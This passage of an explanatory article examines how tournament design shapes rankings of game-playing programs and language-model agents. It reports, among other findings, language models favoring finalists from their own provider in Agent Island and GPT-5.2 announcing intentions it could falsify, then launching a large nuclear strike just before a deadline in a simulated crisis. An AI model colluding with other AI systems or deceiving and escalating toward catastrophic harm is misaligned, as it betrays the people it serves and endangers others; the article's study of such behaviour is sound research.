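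The winning leader program played tit for tat against outsiders, and it outscored other tit-for-tat programs because it had helpers in the tournament. The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), nevertheless quotes team member Nick Jennings as saying, "Our solution beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy."

Even a few helpers are enough for a team to win. Rogers and colleagues tested their method against 18 standard strategies. Tit for tat came fourth when there was no team in the field and no random errors. The table shows how often a team won when its leader played tit for tat against outsiders.

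| Helpers | Tournaments won, no errors | Tournaments won, one move in ten goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 48% |
| 2 | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 90% | 96% |

Errors help the team because they disrupt cooperation between ordinary reciprocators, who retaliate against accidental defections. Team members that have recognized each other can ignore an occasional mistake.

The Southampton team also changed which of the other entries looked good. Slany and Kienreich attribute grim trigger's high finish to the large number of Southampton programs that always defected against outsiders. Grim trigger never tries to restore cooperation, whereas their own OmegaTitForTat, a more forgiving version of tit for tat, kept trying, lost points each time and finished 7 points behind grim trigger. Forgiveness was a small disadvantage in this field, although it usually helps among programs willing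 to cooperate again. The negative correlation between points and match wins in the 2004 tournament comes from the same field of 223 programs, so Southampton's play may have influenced it too.

Slany and Kienreich had tried to enter a team with more than 10,000 copies of one helper, but the organizers admitted only one copy. They calculated that with another 100 helpers, their leader would have risen from sixth place to first without playing any better against outsiders, scoring 196,291 points against 137,057 for Southampton's best program.

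Limiting the number of entries helps only partly. The 2005 contest allowed 20 programs per institution, but by then more researchers were submitting teams, and leaders from different teams took three of the top four places in the error-free tournament. Slany and Kienreich also entered programs under an invented name, and the organizers apparently did not notice. Organizers also cannot always identify a team from its play. In a league restricted to single entries, Slany and Kienreich suspected that two low-scoring programs were helping the winner score, but then found that the same programs had also helped their own OmegaTitForTat, and decided that it was most likely a coincidence. They also prove that no general procedure can determine, for every set of programs, whether its members are colluding.

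An evolutionary tournament, which repeats the games and copies the high scorers, can break up a team. According to *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), the Southampton scheme fails in such tournaments because the helpers soon die out, leaving their leaders with nobody to exploit. But Rogers and colleagues found that when moves often went wrong, their helpers scored well by cooperating with one another and so survived, and a team with four helpers won 94 percent of the tournaments.

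Language models could favor one another without anyone planning it. In *Agent Island*, models were more likely to vote for finalists from their own provider. A provider with many models in the pool could benefit from this tendency even if its models were no more skilled than the others.

### Duplicate entrants

Identical entries can distort a ranking without helping one another. In the four-program tournament with own-copy matches, always defect came last with 88 points. If someone enters a second copy of always cooperate, every other program plays one more match against it. Always defect gains 50 points and finishes first with 138, while tit for tat and grim trigger gain 30 each and finish with 129.

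Ratings based on wins have the same weakness. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. If a second scissors player enters, rock wins two of its three matches and paper loses two of its three. Rock now has the highest rating and paper the lowest, though none of the original players has changed.

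Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, point out that people could exploit this. Chatbot Arena, for example, ranks language models by which of two answers users prefer, and users can submit as many prompts as they like. Someone could raise a model's rating by repeatedly submitting the kinds of prompts it handles best.

A rating method is clone-invariant if adding an exact copy of an entrant gives the copy the same rating as the original and leaves every other rating unchanged. In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a method with this property. It rates each strategy by its expected score against a Nash equilibrium, a mix of strategies for each player from which neither can gain by switching. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium gives each choice a third of the weight. If a second scissors player is added, the two share one third between them,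 so all the ratings stay equal.

Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games. Other games can have several equilibria that lead to different rankings, as the four-program tournament does. If everyone plays tit for tat, each player gets 30 points a match, and a player who switched to always defect would get 14. If everyone always defects, each player gets 10 points, and one who switched to tit for tat would get 9. Both situations are equilibria, but tit for tat rates higher than always defect in the first and lower in the second.

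Marris and colleagues avoid choosing between them. Their method uses a plan that assigns a strategy to every player, possibly at random. No player can raise their average payoff by ignoring the plan and always using the same strategy. Among all such plans, the method picks the one where even the least harmful switch lowers the player's average payoff as much as possible. A strategy's deviation rating is the average change in a player's payoff from switching to it, so it is never above zero. The method was the first clone-invariant one for games with any number of players and any payoffs.

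In the four-program tournament, tit for tat, grim trigger and always defect all get a deviation rating of about −3.3, and always cooperate gets −6.0. Adding a second copy of always cooperate changes none of these ratings, so the method solves the problem of duplicates, but it doesn't distinguish the reciprocators from the defector. Ties like this are common. When Marris and colleagues applied the method to the results of language models from 2024 on 18 types of task, four models with different strengths tied for first place.

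Voting methods partly protect rankings from the effects of duplicates. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that Ranked Pairs, which builds a ranking from head-to-head majorities, keeps the same winner when copies of a candidate enter an ordinary election. But *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such methods protect only against duplicate candidates. Duplicate prompts can still affect the result because they count as additional votes, which these methods are meant to respond to.

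Clone invariance also applies only to exact copies. Two versions of a model from the same company may behave alike in most situations without being identical, so a designer still has to check whether one family of models dominates the pool.

### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Entrants that know their opponents in advance can prepare for them specifically. Melting Pot, a 2021 benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, therefore tests agents with partners they have not met before. It separates the rules of a game from the background population, the other players that the designer puts into the game. The agent under test is called the focal agent.

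*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a 2024 contest that applied this approach to language models. The focal agent joined a group of mostly background players in "visitor" scenarios, while copies of it formed the majority in "resident" scenarios.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why a designer might use both visitor and resident scores. In a group of five players who meet one another in ten-round matches, a defector visiting four unconditional cooperators averages 50 points a match, while a visitor playing tit for tat averages 30. If four defectors are the residents and an unconditional cooperator visits, each defector also plays the other three and averages only 20. Four residents playing tit for tat would still average 30. The defector would therefore rank first on visitor scores alone but last on resident scores alone.

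The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the instructions and code they built around it. There were five kinds of situation:

- friends choosing which pub to visit together
- merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
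- reality-show contestants playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma

Teams practiced on public scenarios, but the organizers kept 14 others, with different background players, for the evaluation.

The organizers chose situations in which an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. Most background players were open to cooperation, but the organizers included some that were not, to test whether agents could avoid exploitation. The results therefore show how well agents cooperate when cooperation is rewarded, but reveal little about what they would do if they could score higher by exploiting a partner.

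The average agent scored 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. The best agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behavior. Several participants reported much higher scores in practice runs than in the evaluation, which suggests they had tailored their agents to the public scenarios.

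The leading agents and the baseline then played one another in a final. The table shows each finalist's first-stage rank among all 26 agents.

| Agent | First-stage rank (Elo) | Rank in the final (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 (1564) | 1 (1561) |
| fluffyagent | 2 (1577) | 2 (1538) |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 5 (1562) | 3 (1533) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 (1566) | 4 (1476) |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 (1477) | 5 (1459) |
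| in2ai_megamind | 1 (1588) | 6 (1433) |

The first-stage leader came last in the final, behind the baseline. Only 26 points separated the top five in the first stage, so chance alone would probably have changed their order somewhat. But the leader fell a long way, and three voting methods agreed with Elo on the top three finalists. An agent that did well with the organizers' background players did not necessarily do well with other leading agents.

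### Language models in different pools

The opponents also affect how cooperative a language model appears. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested models against 240 classical strategies using Axelrod's payoffs. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. The models often settled into mutual cooperation with highly cooperative strategies but shifted toward defection against strategies that defected a lot. They accumulated wins more slowly against strategies that adapted to their play. A cooperation rate measured against only one of these groups would therefore misrepresent how the models treat the others.

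The study also reports that models performed as well as or better than the best classical strategies, but it doesn't name the models or publish a ranking. It reports in one place that models adapted to a change of opponent faster than people did, and in another that they adapted more slowly. One table gives the models an average of 4.25 points a round against fixed strategies, with a cooperation rate of 81 percent. If both figures cover the same rounds, they can't both be right, because a player earns at most 3 points when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, which limits the average at that cooperation rate to about 3.4. These problems make the study weak evidence that models match or beat the classical strategies.

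In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) varied who played whom in tournaments between six copies of one small model. In the first version, there were no teams and every copy played every other. In the second, the copies were split into two teams of three and played only members of the other team. In the third, they kept the teams but everyone played everyone. The prompts called the moves "action_a" and "action_b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the models. Players could leave a match early. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

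| Model | Everyone plays, no teams | Other team only | Everyone plays, with teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Phi-4 cooperated more than three times as often when it met both teammates and rivals as when it met only rivals. Most of the extra cooperation by Phi-4 and Qwen3 was with teammates. Cogito treated the two groups much more alike. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its higher cooperation rate may partly reflect confusion.

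The goal in the prompt changed along with the opponents. Models were told to aim for the highest personal score in the first version, the highest group score in the second and both in the third. Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more often in the opening round of the third version, when the prompt hid which team the opponent belonged to. They could not have been responding to a known teammate, so the new goal may explain part of the increase. Separating the two effects would require running all three versions with the same goal. Tonini and Galke don't report which players won, because players that left matches early had played different numbers of rounds.

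## Setting the length of play and the error rate

The number of rounds in a match can reverse a ranking even if no program changes its behavior. Suppose each match lasts n rounds in the original four-program tournament, which has two tit for tats, one grim trigger and one always defect. Each of the three reciprocators earns 3n points against each of the other two and n − 1 against the defector, for a total of 7n − 1. The defector earns n + 4 points in each of its three matches, for a total of 3n + 12.

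| Rounds per match | Each reciprocator | Always defect | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 15 | Always defect |
| 2 | 13 | 18 | Always defect |
| 3 | 20 | 21 | Always defect |
| 4 | 27 | 24 | Reciprocators |
| 10 | 69 | 42 | Reciprocators |
| 200 | 1,399 | 612 | Reciprocators |

The defector gets its whole advantage in the first round of each match, before anyone can retaliate. In each later round, a reciprocator earns 4 points more than the defector, so the reciprocators take the lead in the fourth round. But under match-win scoring, the defector wins all three matches by 5 points however long they last.

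These programs follow the same rules at any length. Language models may not, especially if they know when a match will end.

### When players know the last round

If both players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, constant defection is the only outcome in which both players would make their best reply at every point the match could reach, including points it never reaches.

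The argument requires both players to be rational and each to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. A small doubt can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a player in a ten-round match thinks the opponent either plays tit for tat or always defects. The player can always defect, or it can play tit for tat until the last round and then defect.

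| Player's plan | Points against tit for tat | Points against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |
| Tit for tat, then defect in round 10 | 32 | 9 |

The cooperative plan risks 1 point to gain 18, so it is better on average if the chance of meeting tit for tat is more than one in 19.

Backward induction also assumes that a player who has seen the opponent cooperate many times will still expect it to defect in the next round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers consider the argument self-defeating, because a player could do better by acting "irrationally" to make the opponent doubt its rationality. In practice, people play long matches of known length much as they play matches of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

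Language models differ widely in those last rounds. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told 25 models how many rounds they would play. The table shows how often three of them cooperated in ten-round games, which included the prisoner's dilemma and games about contributing to a shared fund.

| Model | First round | Last round |
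|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in round 9, so it was clearly responding to the ending. Claude's decline from round 1 to round 10 is harder to interpret. Much of it may be ordinary retaliation, because some of the fixed strategies it played against defect, and it cooperated only 4.5 percent of the time after an opponent defected. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may simply not apply backward induction. The newest models played each opponent only once in each game, so their individual percentages are imprecise.

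In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had five models play one another and copies of themselves. When the prompt specified at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it specified exactly ten, none of the models used backward induction. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game but never earlier. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated to the end, even though defecting in the last round earns more whatever the opponent does.

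Announcing the last round can therefore separate models that would otherwise tie. Against tit for tat, a model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth wins 32–27, while one that cooperates throughout draws 30–30. The late defection gains only 2 points, but under match-win scoring it turns a draw into a win. If neither model knew which round was the last, both would probably draw.

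Some researchers hide the length instead. Games in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) last 30 rounds, but the prompt mentions only a good chance that play will continue. This choice affects how results should be interpreted. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated in about 90 percent of moves through all 15 rounds. The paper's first version compared this with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. That prediction did not apply because the prompts had told the models nothing about when the game would end, and the researchers later corrected the paper.

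Comparing known and uncertain endings also requires matches of similar length. Singh and colleagues compared matches with a known length of 50 rounds to matches of uncertain length that averaged only 20. They found that the language models' wins and point leads grew with the number of rounds, so a difference between the two formats could come from the extra rounds instead of the known ending.

### How likely another round must be

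When players don't know which round will be the last, cooperation can be worthwhile because a defection now may bring retaliation later. How much this matters depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that a match continues after each round. If δ is 0.9, a match lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average.

A player who always cooperates with tit for tat expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

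points. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating earns at least as much when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

Alternating between defection and cooperation is a more serious threat. It earns 5 points in the first round, nothing in the second while tit for tat retaliates, then 5 again, for an expected total of

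5/(1 − δ²)

Against tit for tat, cooperating earns at least as much as alternating when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. This requirement is stricter than the one for constant defection because tit for tat cooperates again after the alternator does, so the alternator can exploit it every second round. Axelrod proved that if neither constant defection nor alternation does better against tit for tat than cooperating, no other strategy does. Grim trigger needs only δ ≥ 1/2, because it never cooperates again after a defection.

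The table shows the expected points from each approach against tit for tat.

| Chance of ending after each round | Continuation probability | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

These thresholds determine whether anyone can gain by exploiting tit for tat, not which strategy wins in a particular field. In the four-program tournament, the reciprocators outscore the other programs if matches last more than 3.25 rounds on average, which means the chance of a match ending after each round must be below about 31 percent. Matches would need to be longer in a field with more unconditional cooperators.

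Pal and colleagues tested whether models adjust to the chance of the game ending by setting it at 1, 10, 20 and 50 percent. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of a previous round. As the end became more likely, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some of these situations, as theory predicts. GPT-4o changed its choices with no steady pattern. Llama 3.3 played grim trigger at every setting, and that strategy is still a best reply to itself at 50 percent.

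Claude Sonnet 4 didn't adjust either, but its strategy was easier to exploit. It defected after being exploited and cooperated again after both players had defected. Against this rule, a constant defector alternates between earning 5 points and 1, starting with 5. Over an endless match that averages 3 points, the same as cooperating, but the defector does better whenever the match might end because the 5 comes first. Even so, Claude's strategy won 12 of 15 round-robin tournaments among the five models' strategies, which shows that a strategy a constant defector could exploit can still come first when the pool contains no constant defector.

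### An evolutionary tournament with three chances of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested language models on both sides of these thresholds. They ran seven evolutionary tournaments, in which the models made 31,949 decisions and explained each one. Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every agent played every other in each of five phases, making 276 matches per phase. The prompts gave the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, told the models to maximize their total score and stated the chance that the match would end after each round. No match could exceed 30 rounds.

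The table shows the results for an older pair of Google and OpenAI models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a newer pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. In one tournament, the researchers put a random player back into the population in each phase.

| Tournament | Gemini cooperation | OpenAI cooperation | Gemini copies, start to end | OpenAI copies, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
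| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 to 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 2 to 16 | 2 to 0 |
| Newer models, 10%, random player returns | 84.4% | 87.3% | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2 |

The seventh tournament included four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, plus a random player and a Bayesian program that estimates its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply. Each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, and all three models cooperated in more than 92 percent of their moves. Gemini finished with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

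When the chance of a match ending after each round was 10 or 25 percent, the continuation probability was above both thresholds, and cooperative models survived. At 75 percent, it was below both, and matches lasted only 1.33 rounds on average, which rarely left time for retaliation. Gemini switched almost entirely to defection. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and had disappeared by the third phase, along with tit for tat. The only survivors were Gemini and suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent.

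The models' explanations fit this difference. Two other language models classified a sample of them, and where they agreed, Gemini mentioned the chance of ending in 146 of 148 explanations from the 75 percent tournament, compared with three of ten for GPT-4o mini. In one of the rare cases where Gemini cooperated, it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds.

#### How the copying rule turned scores into survival

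In the 75 percent tournament, Gemini averaged 2.207 points per move and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.171. This gap of 0.036 points looks too small to explain the result because the averages cover different phases. GPT-4o mini played only in the first two, when there were still many cooperators. In the last two, only Gemini and suspicious tit for tat remained, and they earned about 1 point per move by defecting against each other. If Gemini's average weights each phase equally, it must have averaged about 3 points per move in the first three. Its advantage while the two models were competing was therefore much larger than 0.036 points.

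The copying rule then enlarged that advantage. Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated each strategy's next population as

current copies × (its average score / the average across strategies)²

Suppose two strategies have two copies each, and one scores 40 percent above average while the other scores 15 percent below.

| Copying rule | Strategy 40% above average | Strategy 15% below average |
|---|---|---|
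| In proportion to score | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| In proportion to squared score | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Squared, then rounded | 4 | 1 |

If the rounded numbers add up to more than 24, the rule removes copies of the lowest-scoring strategy, one at a time, then moves on to the next lowest. A strategy can therefore disappear without scoring especially badly. This trimming probably removed GPT-4o mini's two copies, because rounding alone would have eliminated them only if the model had scored less than half the average, which is unlikely given its 2.171 points.

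Rounding can also hide differences in score. With the newer models and a 25 percent chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as an equilibrium. But a strategy with two copies keeps two if it scores anywhere from 13 percent below average to 12 percent above. In a population of thousands, differences of this size could have built up from phase to phase.

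The researchers ran each condition only once, so chance may have influenced the final numbers. GPT-4o mini also made few decisions in the 75 percent tournament. The paper reports 194, but its figures of five defections and 95.7 percent cooperation imply about 116. All the models are now old. Pal and colleagues tested some newer ones, but without copying and with the chance of ending never above 50 percent. The tournament is good evidence that the chance of ending can determine which disposition survives, but poor evidence of how these companies' current models would behave.

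### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

A deadline can change behavior in more complicated games too. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. A knockout ended the game, and if there was none, the side that was ahead at the end won. Some scenarios had a deadline, while others were open-ended.

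| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Claude came first in the open-ended games and last in those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many games of each type the designer included.

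GPT-5.2 also became much more aggressive when games had a deadline. Its typical peak escalation rose from a show of nuclear force in open-ended games to a level beyond threatening a strategic nuclear attack. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had expected a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats.

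Match-win scoring rewards such gambles, as it rewards risky play by a poker agent that is behind with a few hands left. In an open-ended game, a side that is behind may recover later, so it has less reason to gamble.

However, the deadlines were part of the scenarios. A scenario about a regime's survival differs from one about an alliance in more than its time limit, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The samples are also small. GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games against other models. A stronger test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

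### When moves go wrong

Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced the action a model had chosen with a more aggressive one. Only that model knew it was a mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini did so once, deliberately. A benchmark that recorded only the final actions would make GPT-5.2 look the most willing to start such a war, so designers who add errors should also record the action each player chose.

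Errors of this kind, known as noise, also affect what the players do next. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first returns to cooperation. The first then retaliates, and they keep taking turns to defect until another error either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting.

In a long match, the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. Their average score is therefore

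(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

points a round, instead of 3. Two players choosing at random would do equally well. Rarer errors don't change this long-run average, but they take longer to have their full effect. If each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, two tit-for-tat players average 2.94 points over ten rounds and 2.46 over 200. A short tournament can therefore hide a weakness that a longer one would reveal.

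More forgiving strategies recover faster. Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after a defection, which breaks the cycle of retaliation. When two win-stay lose-shift players meet, one mistaken defection leads both to defect once, and then both return to cooperation. The table shows how strategies do in long matches against copies of themselves when 1 percent of moves go wrong. The last column shows how much each strategy gives away to a constant defector without errors.

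| Strategy | Average against its own copy, with errors | What always defect earns against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgives 10% of defections | 2.91 | 1.40 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgives one-third of defections | 2.97 | 2.33 |

Without errors, all five strategies would average 3 points against their own copies. A 1 percent error rate is enough to make their averages differ, and grim trigger then scores almost as low as constant defection.

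Too much forgiveness gives opponents a reason to defect, though. If generous tit for tat forgives a share g of defections, a player who alternates between defection and cooperation averages (5 + 3g)/2 points a round against it. This exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation once g is above one-third. Contrite tit for tat avoids some of this risk by forgiving only retaliation for its own mistaken defections, so it has to know which mistakes were its own.

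The best amount of forgiveness therefore depends on the opponents as well as the error rate. When errors were added to Axelrod's second tournament, the relatively uncooperative program that won faced many opponents it could exploit, unlike the identical partners in the table.

Language models can become more forgiving when they play in a less predictable field. In the tournament where Payne and Alloui-Cros kept reintroducing a random player, Gemini cooperated after 11.0 percent of the rounds in which an opponent had exploited it, compared with 3.4 percent in the ordinary tournament with the same chance of ending. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 23.4 and 15.5 percent. But the random player's defections were its normal play, so the tournament did not test how models respond to errors. Forgiving those defections did not make that player more likely to cooperate later.

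## Testing which dispositions spread when winners are copied

A ranking shows how dispositions scored in one field of players. If developers or users copy whatever scored well, the field changes, and a disposition that did well at first may later die out, as HARRINGTON's did in Axelrod's simulation. Two standard models of this copying are the replicator equation, for very large populations in which luck averages out, and the Moran process, for small populations in which a lower-scoring type can still take over by chance.

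### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains several types of player who meet at random. Type i makes up a share x_i of the population and earns an average of A_ij points against type j. Its expected payoff is therefore

f_i = A_i1 x_1 + A_i2 x_2 + …

and the average payoff in the whole population is

f̄ = x_1 f_1 + x_2 f_2 + …

The replicator equation says how fast each share changes:

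rate of change of x_i = x_i (f_i − f̄)

A type grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less. A rare type changes slowly because it has few members to copy. A type with no members stays at zero, so the equation never introduces a new strategy.

Suppose a population contains only tit for tat and always defect, and they play ten-round matches with Axelrod's payoffs. Tit for tat earns 30 points against itself and 9 against always defect. Always defect earns 14 against tit for tat and 10 against itself.

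| Share playing tit for tat | Tit for tat's average | Always defect's average | What happens to tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.05 | 10.20 | Shrinks |
| 10% | 11.10 | 10.40 | Grows |
| 50% | 19.50 | 12.00 | Grows |

The two averages are equal when one player in 17, or about 6 percent, plays tit for tat. Tit for tat takes over above that share, and always defect takes over below it. In matches of n rounds, the tipping point is 1/(2n − 3). It is one-third for three rounds and a quarter of 1 percent for 200, so a much smaller group of tit-for-tat players can spread when matches are longer. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) reports a related result for a different set of strategies, in which pure defection dies out as the players' sequences of moves get longer.

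### Evolutionary stability

Both end states in this example resist small changes. Maynard Smith's idea of evolutionary stability makes this precise. If E(S, T) is what strategy S earns against strategy T, then S is evolutionarily stable when, for every other strategy T, one of these conditions holds:

- E(S, S) > E(T, S), so a rare newcomer does worse against the majority than the majority does against itself.
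- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), so the newcomer ties against the majority but loses ground once it starts to meet its own kind.

Always defect and tit for tat each meet the first condition against the other. Always defect scores 10 against itself, while tit for tat scores 9 against it. Tit for tat scores 30 against itself, while always defect scores 14 against it. Both strategies are therefore stable, and which one a population ends up with depends on where it starts. A stable strategy isn't necessarily good for the population, since a population of defectors earns a third of what a population of reciprocators does.

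Tit for tat isn't fully stable, though, because it meets neither condition against always cooperate. In a population with only these two strategies, both earn exactly the same, so always cooperate can become common by chance. Once it makes up more than four-ninths of the population, a rare defector earns more than everyone else and can spread.

### The Moran process

In a small population, luck matters from the start. The Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958, repeats three steps:

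1. Every player plays every other player, and the points are added up.
2. One player produces a copy of itself. A player with twice the points has twice the chance of being the one.
3. The copy replaces a player drawn at random, whatever that player's score.

The process stops when all players are of one type. Because the copying is random, a low-scoring type sometimes takes over, so a result means little unless it is compared with what chance alone would produce. If all players always score the same, each is equally likely to be the one whose copies eventually fill the population, so a type that starts with 4 of 12 players takes over in one-third of runs. Only a higher rate shows that selection favors the type.

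With two types, there is an exact formula. Let r_i be the other type's average score divided by this type's when this type has i members. If it starts with k of the N players, its chance of taking over is

(1 + r_1 + r_1r_2 + … + r_1r_2…r_(k−1)) / (1 + r_1 + r_1r_2 + … + r_1r_2…r_(N−1))

When scores are always equal, every term is 1, so the numerator sums to k and the denominator to N, giving the neutral benchmark of k/N. If a type with 4 of 12 players always scores 10 percent more than the other type, its chance of winning rises from 33 to 47 percent. If it always scores 10 percent less, its chance falls only to 21 percent, so a worse strategy can win quite often in a population this small.

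The formula uses ratios of scores, while the replicator equation uses differences. Adding 10 points to every payoff would leave the replicator equation's predictions unchanged but make the Moran process more random. (Multiplying the payoffs, which can increase selection pressure under some copying rules, has no effect on the Moran process.)

### Aggressive strategies from GPT-4o and Claude

In January 2025, Willis, Du and colleagues used the Moran process to test strategies from the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*). They asked each model to describe in plain language 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o then turned all the descriptions into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs.

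Each player in the simulation had an attitude and, for every match, drew one of the 25 programs for that attitude at random. Copying a player copied its attitude. The experiment therefore shows how well a model's version of aggression competes with its version of cooperation, but not which the model would choose without being told.

The table shows the average points per round for GPT-4o's strategies under the basic prompt, without noise.

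| Player's attitude | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 2.05 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.51 |
| Neutral | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.51 |

Aggression beats both other attitudes head to head, by 2.09 to 1.55 and by 2.26 to 1.55. It would therefore rank first by head-to-head results but last by average points.

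Aggression also does better against itself than the other attitudes do against it, since 1.81 is more than 1.55, so it is evolutionarily stable. In a large population of only aggressive and cooperative players, with a share p of them aggressive, aggression earns more when

1.81p + 2.09(1 − p) > 1.55p + 3.00(1 − p)

This simplifies to 0.26p > 0.91(1 − p), or p > 0.78. Being aggressive gains a player 0.26 points a round against another aggressor but loses 0.91 against a cooperator, so aggression spreads only if more than about 78 percent of the population is already aggressive.

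Willis and colleagues' populations had just 12 players and began either with four of each attitude or with eight aggressive players and two each of the others. A player's total score per round, added up over its 11 opponents, shows how differently the two populations start:

| Starting population | Aggressive | Cooperative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each | 22.83 | 27.16 | 27.13 |
| Eight aggressive, two of each other | 21.37 | 21.38 | 21.37 |

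When the three attitudes start in equal numbers, aggressive players score well below the others. With eight aggressors among the 12 players, all three attitudes score almost exactly the same. This balance point is 67 percent aggressors instead of 78 percent, mainly because each aggressor meets one fewer aggressor than the other players do, as hawks do in a small hawk–dove group.

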